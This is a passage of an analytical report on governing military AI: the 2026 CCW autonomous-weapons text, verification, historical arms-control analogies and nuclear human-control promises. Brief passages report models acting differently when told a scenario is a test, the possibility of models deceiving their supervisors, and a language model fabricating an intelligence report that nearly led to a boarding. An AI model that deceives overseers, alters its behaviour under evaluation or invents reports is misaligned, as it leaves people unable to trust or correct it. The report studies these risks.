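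Critics also often object to the vague wording. CIGI reports criticism that neither the Political Declaration nor the 2023 Call to Action defines "responsible AI". The Declaration uses "appropriate" or "appropriately" ten times in two pages, usually without saying who decides what is appropriate. This makes breaches harder to judge, because almost any state can argue that its testing was appropriate. Steene and Jenks defend the flexibility, arguing that testing should be more rigorous where failure would do more harm, and that the Declaration covers payroll software as well as weapons. A text limited to weapons could have set stricter requirements.

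Defenders reply that norms usually come before law. Hiebert argues that middle powers should develop a code of conduct now and preserve it until the military powers see its value. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found that international efforts on military AI broadened and deepened during 2025, and three years of UN resolutions have produced a report by the Secretary-General, a meeting and a plan for further dialogue. But a code of conduct can become law between rivals only if they return to the talks, and growing majorities at the UN do not bring that closer while Russia and the United States vote no.

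The other argument for norms is that they spread good practice through armed forces, which needs no agreement between rivals. A military that learns from an ally how to test targeting software becomes less likely to shoot at the wrong ship. For norms to spread such practice, governments would have to replace the word "appropriate" with specific tests and procedures. CIGI recommends norms with this kind of technical and operational detail, and participants in Afina's consultations asked for practical tools and guidance. But the result at A Coruña suggests that fewer governments will sign more specific texts.

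## Could a treaty limit AI weapons, and could anyone check it?

Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 convention restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its parties can add protocols on particular weapons, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995, and each protocol binds the states that ratify it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all parties, so rivals that don't join each other's declarations still meet there. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

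Informal talks began in 2014, and a group of governmental experts took over in 2017. In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to draft the "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding.

### The text of September 2026

Most of the drafting followed a two-tier approach, in which a treaty would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and restrict the rest. It would ban a drone whose effects its users can't predict or contain. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself would stay legal, subject to requirements such as testing and supervision.

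The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report's elements include a definition of the weapons, prohibitions based on the law of war, a requirement of "control and human judgment", measures to reduce risk, and rules on accountability.

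The definition depends on what a weapon can do. In den Bosch told the group on its last day, according to a United Nations transcript, that the purpose of the design and the weapon's main function do not matter. He also distinguished between a class of targets, within which the weapon makes its own choice, and a specific group that officers have already picked, such as a particular formation. The definition covers weapons that choose within a class but seems to exclude those sent against a specific group. On this reading, a Harpy hunting any radar in an area is an autonomous weapon, but a drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot has selected is not. Most of the AI-guided drones in Ukraine would therefore fall outside the rules.

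Reaching consensus weakened the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening provisions that most states supported. The final text omits references to design and development, and to the weapons' predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only the law of war, while earlier drafts covered international law as a whole. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed some of these changes at the last minute. France said work was still needed on subjects including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on weapons that change their own mission parameters, and standards for tests.

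The parties considered the report at a Review Conference, and on 21 November they gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The conference had been asked to start negotiating a binding treaty and did not, though the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed that one was still possible.

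### Who wants a binding treaty

Russia wants no new limits. Its delegate said in September that existing law was enough, that he saw no convincing case for preventive bans, and that each state should decide how to control its own weapons. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Russia disputed the agenda in November, kept out observers such as the European Union and blocked formal negotiations all week. Delegates continued the talks informally to get around the veto.

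The United States also thinks existing law suffices. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) sets out the arguments US delegates repeat, that the law of war already requires human judgement where it matters most and that commanders remain accountable whatever a machine does. The delegates add that a fixed standard of control would handicap American forces against enemies who ignore it. In March 2026 the US delegation refused the phrase "human control", yet in September it praised a text that requires control. The wording may explain the change, since Italy's delegate described that control as exercised "directly or indirectly", which could cover many kinds of control. In November the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

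China's position is less clear. Its delegate supported "continuous development of rules" but did not mention binding ones. In 2022, China had proposed banning only weapons with five features, including being impossible to stop once started and learning to exceed their makers' expectations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that thresholds of this kind exclude most weapons that armed forces have now or will have soon. China could therefore accept such a treaty while giving up almost nothing.

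European states are divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing immediate negotiations. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Two EU diplomats said the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were among the states that resisted binding rules. SIPRI (2025) found that governments weigh more considerations than they voice in the talks, which can wrongly suggest that the only options are a treaty or nothing.

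The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants a binding treaty that goes further than the experts did. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

A large majority of states favour a treaty in principle. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the number at 130. Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* reports that 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024. In October 2026, 163 states backed another resolution in committee. By September 2026, 76 states, 70 of them parties to the Convention, were ready to start negotiating.

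Those 70 could act without the others, because Article 8 of the Convention lets a majority of the parties, currently 65, call a negotiating conference. Campaigners quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuse some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule, and regard a treaty without those states as better than none. South Korea, India and South Africa warn against splitting the work among several forums. The bans on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which governments negotiated outside the Convention, offer evidence for both positions. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the mine ban because they fear Russia. Such a treaty might still spare many civilians, but it would probably not include both sides of any of the most dangerous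 rivalries.

### Rules written to protect civilians

When the delegates narrowed their text to the law of war, which governs how armed forces fight, they dropped the law on whether a state may use force at all, found above all in the UN Charter. That branch of law has the most to do with escalation. Most of the law of war also applies only once an armed conflict exists, so it largely does not cover two fleets that are still only threatening each other.

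The Red Cross proposal shows that a rule designed to protect civilians may do little to prevent escalation. Its working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries troops. An autonomous weapon might attack the bus after it had gone back to carrying civilians, whereas a missile, a tank, a military radar or a warship never becomes a civilian object. The argument is sound if the purpose is to protect civilians, but those military objects are also the targets whose loss would most alarm a rival state. India's reported use of Harpys against Pakistani radars in May 2025 would have complied with the proposed rule, and so would an autonomous strike on a radar that warns of nuclear attack. The ban on targeting people would change little in a naval standoff, because software that attacks ships is not designed to target the people aboard them.

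### Limits that would also calm a crisis

Some measures that delegates drafted to protect civilians would also reduce escalation. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' provisional December draft, recommended limiting the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. It also recommended that users be able to deactivate a weapon in time, or that the weapon destroy or disable itself. Panama regretted in September that the adopted report leaves out some practical guidance on exercising control, so the experts will have to return to some of these questions by 2028.

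In the patrol-boat example, 10,000 contacts a day led to an expected 0.005 escalations a day. Suppose an area limit halves the number of contacts, and a time limit lets the boats use their weapons autonomously for only 12 hours a day. The expected number of escalations falls to 0.00125 a day, or one every 800 days, and the chance of an escalation during a 30-day standoff falls from about 14% to about 4%. A cap on attacks matters most when errors cluster. If the software makes a hundred errors in an afternoon and reviewers catch 90, the boats attack ten times. If there are five boats and each needs new authorisation from a person after one attack, they can attack at most five times without it.

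A weapon that disables itself after a set time would also solve the problem of a boat that loses its radio link and fights on after a ceasefire. The idea dates back to at least 1907, when a Hague convention banned unanchored naval mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. A later CCW protocol requires mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy or deactivate themselves.

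The December draft contained no figures for these limits, so each state would set its own maximum area and duration, and could set generous ones. It also mostly used the word "should". A navy has the strongest reason to raise its limits in a crisis, when the other side may capture a boat that switches itself off.

### What a two-tier treaty would leave open

A two-tier treaty could leave each of the main routes to escalation at least partly open. The proposals would not set a minimum time for a machine to wait before returning fire, so the danger from speed would remain. Turkey recorded its understanding that the text does not rule out autonomous functions for self-protection if a person has approved the mission's parameters beforehand. A patrol boat that fired back after mistaking a warning shot for an attack would be acting in self-protection.

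The definition excludes software that only advises, because it does not attack anything. The treaty would therefore not cover Maven, missile-warning software or a language model that drafts plans for a general, even though such models recommended nuclear threats in simulated crises.

A treaty could help more with errors, but the experts removed the text's references to predictability and reliability, which addressed errors most directly. None of the drafts would help a state tell a malfunction from an order, stop leaders from sending machines where they would not send crews, or prevent a lawful strike on a target that its owner regards as part of its nuclear deterrent.

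The ban could also leave states with some prohibited weapons, because the December draft allowed them to keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants called this a loophole. The chair had taken the exception from the cluster munitions ban but left out that treaty's requirement that states report what they keep. Software makes the exception more worrying, because even a small stock would preserve a program that a factory could later install in thousands more weapons.

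### Why rivals rarely agree to limit weapons

Rivals would often both be better off if they limited their weapons and saved the money, yet they seldom do. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered an explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to know that it is complying, but the same access may reveal where those forces are and how to defeat them. If proving compliance requires a state to reveal more than it safely can, no agreement is possible, even if both sides want one. Coe and Vaynman found this obstacle in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War.

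The two navies from the previous section illustrate the trade-off. Each gets 3 points if both test their software fully and 1 point if both field it early, and a navy that fields early while its rival tests gets 4. Now suppose they sign a treaty with inspections, and that if one navy is caught cheating, its rival fields early too and both get 1.

value of cheating = 4 × (1 − chance of being caught) + 1 × chance of being caught

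Inspectors must catch more than a third of cheats to make cheating worth less than the 3 points for compliance. Each navy must also lose less than 2 points from the secrets that inspections reveal, or both would do better with no treaty. Counting ships might easily meet both conditions. But a navy could lose far more than 2 points if inspectors examined its targeting software closely enough to catch a third of cheats, because an enemy who has studied the software can learn how to fool it. If a crisis raised the value of fielding early alone from 4 points to 8, inspectors would have to catch more than 71% of cheats, and quickly.

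In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the theory to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. They argue that when outsiders can't easily tell the two uses apart, inspectors have to look more closely, and that when the technology is embedded throughout the economy and the armed forces, close inspection reveals more information unrelated to the agreement. Arms control is hardest when both are true. Military AI seems to be a clear example, because banks, hospitals and military targeting cells use the same chips and often the same models.

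*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, notes that the 1972 convention banning biological weapons still has no formal verification regime after decades of negotiation. They blame the mix of governments and private firms, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the fact that most of the research is dual-use, all of which also apply to AI.

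### Two old limits in the same war

Even if compliance can be verified, a government may keep a rule until a war begins and then drop it. Two limits from before the Second World War are a useful comparison because the main belligerents in Europe had accepted both.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship without first putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if land or another vessel was near enough. A protocol of 1936 opened the rule to every state, and by 1939 almost fifty had accepted it, including Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States.

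German submarines began the war under orders to obey the rule against sinking merchant ships without warning. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, the submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 110 people. Its commander had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser. Hitler responded by forbidding attacks on passenger ships, but the British government concluded from the sinking that Germany had already abandoned the rule.

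Each side's precautions then gave the other a reason to go further. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which made it dangerous for a submarine to surface and give a warning. Germany gradually lifted its restrictions, and in August 1940 it declared a total blockade of Britain. The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely because German submarines sank ships without warning, but in December 1941 it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol, but did not base his sentence on that violation, partly because the British and American navies had done much the same.

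The ban on poison gas lasted longer. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas in war but allowed states to stockpile it, and it had no inspectors. Germany and its enemies in Europe built up large stocks, and Germany also had nerve agents that the Allies lacked. The Nazi state murdered millions of people with gas in its camps, but the armies in Europe did not use it against each other on any significant scale, even when Germany faced total defeat. The restraint also held after December 1943, when German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari and accidentally released the mustard gas it was carrying for possible retaliation. The gas killed dozens of people, but neither side responded with gas.

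The difference lies mostly in what each rule made states give up and how the enemy could retaliate. The submarine rule took away surprise, the submarine's main advantage, and it was hard to apply once merchant ships carried guns and radios. Gas was rarely decisive, the line between some gas and none was clear, and an army that used it could expect to be gassed in turn. The ban failed where the victim could not retaliate in kind, as when Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China.

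A rule that software must wait for a person before it returns fire looks uncomfortably like the submarine rule, because it gives up the advantage navies buy the software for. Limits on where and for how long the software may operate would give up less of that advantage and might last longer. International Institute for Peace's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* cites the ban on blinding lasers as a case of states outlawing a weapon before anyone had fully developed it. That ban still stands, but few armed forces seem to have wanted the weapon much. Two or three cases can't prove a pattern, and none of these old rules needed inspectors as much as a software rule would, since survivors can report that a submarine gave no warning but not which program fired at them.

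### What inspectors could look for

On-site inspections work best on things with a physical signature. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart without opening anything, by measuring neutrons to find how the warheads were arranged. Inspectors could similarly check that a drone boat has a working shutdown switch, or count the launchers on its deck. But software has no such signature, so a crew could load a permitted program for the inspection and replace it an hour later.

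If a boat logged what its sensors detected, what its software proposed and who approved the shot, its owner could use the log after an incident to show a rival that nobody had ordered the attack. But logs can be forged, as when Dönitz's command had U-30's paper log altered to hide the sinking of the *Athenia*. To guard against this, a navy could send its rival a short cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, which reveals nothing about the contents. After an incident, the navy could release that day's log, and the rival could check it against the fingerprint. This would prevent a government from rewriting the log afterwards, but not from feeding false data into it.

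Test records could show whether a navy had tested a weapon and under what conditions, including whether it had skipped tests to save time or never tested the software among fishing boats. However, a useful test record also reveals the weapon's weaknesses. If the software mistakes one ship for another in fog, a rival that reads the record would know to attack in fog. Each record also covers only one version of the software, and armed forces may update theirs weekly in wartime.

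Computing hardware is easier to account for than software, because chips are physical objects that come from few factories. Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power that states use for military AI, but they first want researchers to test the hypothesis that computing power tracks risk more closely there than in AI generally. If it holds, monitoring could reveal the secret training of a very large model, one that might plan campaigns or advise a head of state. It would do little to detect a targeting program small enough to run on a drone, or a ministry adapting an existing model. Governments also restrict chip exports to slow their rivals, which gives those rivals a reason to distrust anyone who offers to count their chips.

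Limits on visible platforms avoid the software problem. Two states could cap the number of armed uncrewed vessels or keep them out of a stretch of disputed water. Satellites, patrol aircraft and coastguards could detect most breaches without boarding the vessels or establishing whether they used AI. However, the limit would also cover remotely piloted boats that pose less danger, and a navy that relies on uncrewed vessels to make up for a smaller fleet would lose more from it. Nor would it stop a state from using AI to choose targets for its crewed ships. Still, it is the only one of the five limits that a rival could check quickly enough during a crisis.

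### Checking how a model will behave

Fujimoto and Benz make the stronger argument that there are currently no methods for verifying whether the most advanced models will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. If two states relied on models that could deceive their own supervisors, neither could be sure that the other's forces would honour an arms control agreement, so on this view no such agreement between them could realistically be enforced. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, has not yet produced evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

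Tests can estimate an upper limit on the risk, but they can't show that it is zero. If a model never recommends a nuclear strike in 3,000 independent trials, its rate of doing so under those conditions is probably below 0.1%. But a headquarters that consulted it a thousand times in a crisis might still receive one such recommendation. The estimate also applies only to the conditions tested, and the models in Chupilkin's experiment were much less likely to order a war when the prompt described the scenario as a test. A rival would also need proof that the model in use was the one tested.

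Fujimoto and Benz describe the models persuasively, but their claim implies less about treaties than they suggest. Nobody could verify what Soviet or American leaders would decide in a crisis either. The Cold War treaties instead limited missiles and launchers, which inspectors could count. A treaty on AI could likewise limit the weapons that a model can fire, rather than try to certify how it reasons. Each state would then have to show that a model has no path to the launch controls, which may be difficult without exposing its most secret networks.

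Fujimoto and Benz also report general arguments against arms control. Some critics argue that agreements can make war more likely by upsetting a balance of power that had restrained both sides, and others that no treaty can remove the conflicts of interest that lead to war. Recent events give these critics some support. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. The American and Russian governments had decades of practice inspecting each other's missiles, and they also did the most to keep binding rules on autonomous weapons out of the Geneva text.

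## Does a promise of human control make a crisis safer?

Russia and the United States resisted binding rules in Geneva, yet both have promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Rivals can make such a promise without a treaty or inspectors, even when arms control has failed. The promise makes a crisis safer only if it changes what a state would do or what its rival fears.

### Who has promised what

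All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have promised human control over nuclear weapons in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The seven promises differ in scope and wording. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which covers the information a leader receives as well as the order. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed only "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". India's wording is about as narrow. China wrote in 2025 that human beings must take "the ultimate responsibility", and Russia told a conference in 2026 that human judgement plays a decisive role in the nuclear field. Pakistan supports the principle and urges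 all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it.

In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. This leaves out the advice a president receives before deciding. The Trump administration went further in May 2026, when it promised a human "in the loop" in all cases for both informing and executing the decision. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of that phrase requires a person to select and authorise each target, whereas a person "on the loop" can only step in to stop the machine. But the Arms Control Association finds no agreed definition of how AI may be used in nuclear operations, and no talks among the major nuclear powers about putting the principle into practice.

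Attempts to write the promise of human control into a shared text have mostly failed. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, notes that the 2026 conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. He also cites a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 that urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which AI in their nuclear command systems stays under human control and never starts a decision on nuclear use by itself. The Indian think tank ORF records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted no, although they had jointly promised much the same thing in 2022. Russia also voted no, a few months before it gave its own assurance to the 2026 conference. According to ORF,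 these states did not want commitments that might limit their strategy later.

The newest promise is also the vaguest. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for superintelligence, is the administration's term for AI. In the same interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the agreement more narrowly: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

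The US government broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement issued after the talks contains the agreement. According to China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", a proposal about AI in general. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration that the two men signed up to with Vladimir Putin that day covered nuclear war, UN reform, fuel and immunity from international courts, but not AI, according to Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026).

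### From the satellite to the leader

Many people and machines handle a nuclear warning before it reaches a leader. Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket motors within about a minute of launch, and software separates it from fires, reflections and ordinary space launches. Some minutes later, ground radars may detect the missiles as they rise above the horizon. Officers at a warning centre judge whether an attack is under way and how sure they are. Commanders then brief the leader by telephone and describe prepared options. The leader chooses one, officers check the leader's identity and send the order, and crews launch.

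The 2024 statement protects the leader's choice, but AI could take over most of the earlier work without breaking that promise. Software could sort the sensor data, as the Pentagon's proposed five-second alert tool would, combine satellite, radar and intelligence reports into a single estimate that an attack is probably real, and rank the responses. Kimball fears that leaders with little time will get a menu of countermoves devised by algorithms. In the benchmark of nuclear advice described earlier, language models often changed their recommendation when asked the same question again. A leader who picks the first item on such a menu has still made the decision, as the promise requires, even though software supplied both the information about the attack and the options.

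Some of this has begun. The commander of US nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that AI, which the command uses to analyse large streams of data, was "now integral" to its mission. This use is compatible with every promise the US has made so far.

The word "decision" in the 2024 statement might cover more than the two presidents intended. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, counts assessment, review and consultation as parts of nuclear decision-making. On that reading, software that assesses whether an attack is real is already part of the decision. Neither government has said that it reads the statement this way.

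### How many minutes a leader has

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast might take 12. If a leader wants to launch land-based missiles before the incoming ones destroy them, detection, decision and launch must all happen within that time.

time to decide = flight time − assessing the warning − briefing the leader − sending and carrying out the order

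Suppose, for illustration, that assessment takes 4 minutes, the briefing 6, and sending and carrying out the order 8. The leader then has 30 − 4 − 6 − 8 = 12 minutes to decide about the long-range missile. For the submarine's missile, these steps take 6 minutes longer than the time available, so there is no time for a human decision.

If AI halves the time for assessment and briefing, the leader gets 17 minutes instead of 12 in the first case, but the answer in the second is still −1 minutes. This is a real benefit, and the New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* makes the case for it. A president with a handful of minutes can't weigh much, so a tool that estimates the damage from alternative responses might lead to more careful choices than the present arrangement allows. Whether it does depends on how the five minutes saved are used. Staff could spend them looking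 for a second source, or military planners could come to expect an answer five minutes sooner.

A leader who can wait until after impact to launch has far more time than any software can save. Submarines hidden at sea can retaliate hours or days after an attack. But SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that a state which fears losing its retaliatory forces may adopt a policy of launching on warning, and AI that helps to find submarines and mobile missiles adds to that fear. A promise of human control is therefore worth much less from a state that plans to launch on warning, because the person in control may have almost no time to use their judgement.

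### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more, and rated the alert as highly reliable. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing. He later said he had thought the odds that the alert was real were about even. Investigators eventually attributed it to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

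The episode shows that a person can have relevant knowledge that the sensors lack. Petrov had an idea of what an American attack would look like, and the alert didn't fit it. But he may not have prevented a nuclear war. His job was to report, and his superiors could still have waited for radar confirmation. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have launched on satellite data alone. One case is also weak evidence about people in general. Petrov was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, and he believed some of his colleagues would have passed the alert on.

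The promises also do not protect the role Petrov held. If software had done his job that night and reported five missiles with high confidence, the Soviet leader would still have had the final decision, and a promise like the one made in 2024 would not have been broken.

Petrov's reasoning would not have helped much against a more convincing error either. In November 1979, a training scenario running on American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack, the kind officers expected. They resolved the error by checking the satellites and radars directly, which showed no attack. A tool that combines every feed into one alert could remove this check unless officers can still see each feed separately.

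How much to believe an alert also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that a system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. In a quiet year, when the daily chance of attack is one in a million, an alert has about a 0.1% chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when the daily chance is one in a thousand, the alert has a 50% chance of being real. A frightened leader who puts the daily chance at one in a hundred would be 91% sure the same alert was real. Human judgement supplies the political context that the sensors lack, but people are most likely to misjudge that context in a crisis, when they need it.

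### Perimeter

The "dead hand" system, which some writers cite as a precedent for automated launch, is less automatic than its nickname suggests. The Soviet Union put it into service in 1985 under the name Perimeter. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. It would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and test whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General Staff, launch authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country, radioing launch orders to the surviving missiles. By these accounts, the designers considered removing the officers but decided against it.

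Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the Soviet rocket forces, argued that Perimeter made a crisis safer. A leader who was unsure whether a warning was real could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if he died. Submarines provide the same benefit. His argument suggests that some automation can take pressure off a human decision.

Perimeter is weaker evidence that people in the loop exercise judgement. Officers in a bunker, cut off from their government and told by sensors that nuclear weapons had hit their country, would have had little basis for refusing to launch. Because the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, the system could not reassure or deter anyone at the time. A Russian commander said in 2011 that it was still in service. Outsiders can't tell whether the officers still make the final decision, so Russia's 2026 promise is hardest to check for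 Perimeter, the system where it matters most.

### Is the promise worth having?

The best argument for the promise is that it rules out the most dangerous design while requiring almost no sacrifice. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) credits the 2024 statement with reducing fears that major powers would automate launch decisions, and with showing that they can agree on something in this field. But CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) recalls "a year of grinding diplomacy" before Xi accepted the one-sentence statement. CNAS wanted officials to work out what the promise meant in practice and to extend it to conventional weapons. The Shenzhen understanding, if there is one, would at least do the second.

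AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues instead that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine. If so, the promise rules out something that was unlikely to happen, and the danger lies in arms races, miscalculation and speed. This is mostly persuasive, but it overlooks governments that fear losing their leaders in a first strike. They have the strongest motive to automate, as the Soviet Union partly did. The podcast ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* even presents an automated nuclear chain of command as something that Russia needs and the United States does not. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, add that automation could make nuclear threats more effective, so a state might also want it for bargaining.

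A rival learns little from a promise of human control that is easy to make, because a government that secretly meant to automate its launch system would make the same one. CNAS itself mentions China's poor record with earlier agreements, such as a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. The promise may also be easy to abandon. A state can change a software setting in minutes, and would be under great pressure to do so if it had just lost contact with half of its forces.

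The more common problem is likely to be a person who approves an action based on a false account. In the spring of 2026, according to a CNN report retold in Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, American forces received information that a Chinese ship in Middle Eastern waters was secretly carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Armed troops took off in an aircraft to board the ship. Minutes before the operation, officials who were still looking for corroboration found that a language model had generated the false story. The model, used by an analyst at US Special Operations Command, seems to have mixed secret intercepts with material from the internet. One source told CNN that the mistake could have started a war with China.

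Toyo Keizai counts this as a success for the human in the loop, and it was. But somebody had presumably also approved the take-off based on the same invented report. Bessent's rule that a human be involved would have been satisfied even if nobody had kept checking. The boarding was prevented by the officials' habit of looking for a second source, which none of the promises requires. The public heard about the incident only months later, so there may be others that haven't been reported.

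### Wording that would cover advice

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* offers a better standard. Decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence, and keep "the authority and time to disregard" it. The time requirement is the hardest to meet. The leader in the submarine example has no time to decide, so a state that met this requirement could not plan to launch on warning of such an attack.

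Kimball would go further and keep AI out of the selection of nuclear targets. He would also keep warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority. Physical separation takes longer to undo than a policy, which matters most in a crisis. The lesson of 1979 suggests another clause requiring officers to check any alert against a sensor whose data the AI has not processed. A state can adopt all these measures alone. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative asks every nuclear-armed state to review its own systems for ways in which AI could cause a mistaken launch.

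An international text would be harder to agree on. In December 2024 Russia told the United Nations that it opposed terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" in agreements, because international law does not define them. The objection about definitions is reasonable, but Russia has not proposed any that would cover advice from AI systems.

### What "major" and "involved" would have to mean

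Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. Defining a "major" operation by size, the obvious approach, would miss much of the danger, because a small operation could still cause a crisis to escalate, such as one armed boat sinking a coastguard vessel or one drone destroying an early-warning radar. RAND's example of the cruise missiles in Bosnia showed that the side under attack decides what counts as a major step. A definition aimed at preventing escalation would be based on the target and the place. It would cover any attack on a rival's forces or territory outside an existing war, and in wartime any attack on nuclear forces, their command posts or the sensors that warn of nuclear attack.

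A promise to keep a human "involved" could mean many things, including supervising the software or approving each attack. In the patrol-boat example, the software wrongly labels one contact a day as hostile, and the other side answers 5% of mistaken attacks with force. In the table, a person who only supervises is assumed to stop half of the errors, and a person who approves each attack is assumed to stop 90%. Under these assumptions, supervision lets through five times as many mistaken attacks as approval does.

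| What "involved" means | Errors that people stop | Chance of escalation in a 30-day standoff |
|---|---|---|
| A person switched the software on | 0% | 79% |
| A person watches and can intervene | 50% | 53% |
| A person approves each attack | 90% | 14% |

All three would be consistent with Bessent's words. The United States would probably resist the strictest reading. SIPRI (2026) finds that the US accepts "human control" for nuclear weapons but prefers "human judgement" for conventional ones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions are reserved for humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

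Requiring approval for every shot would also prevent a ship's guns from stopping an incoming missile automatically, and no navy would accept that. A workable rule could let machines shoot down missiles and drones but require a person to approve any attack on a crewed ship, a crewed aircraft or a site on land. The boats in the example would then need approval for almost everything they might wrongly attack, because most of their contacts are crewed fishing boats and ferries.

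## Can hotlines and incident agreements stop an accident from starting a war?

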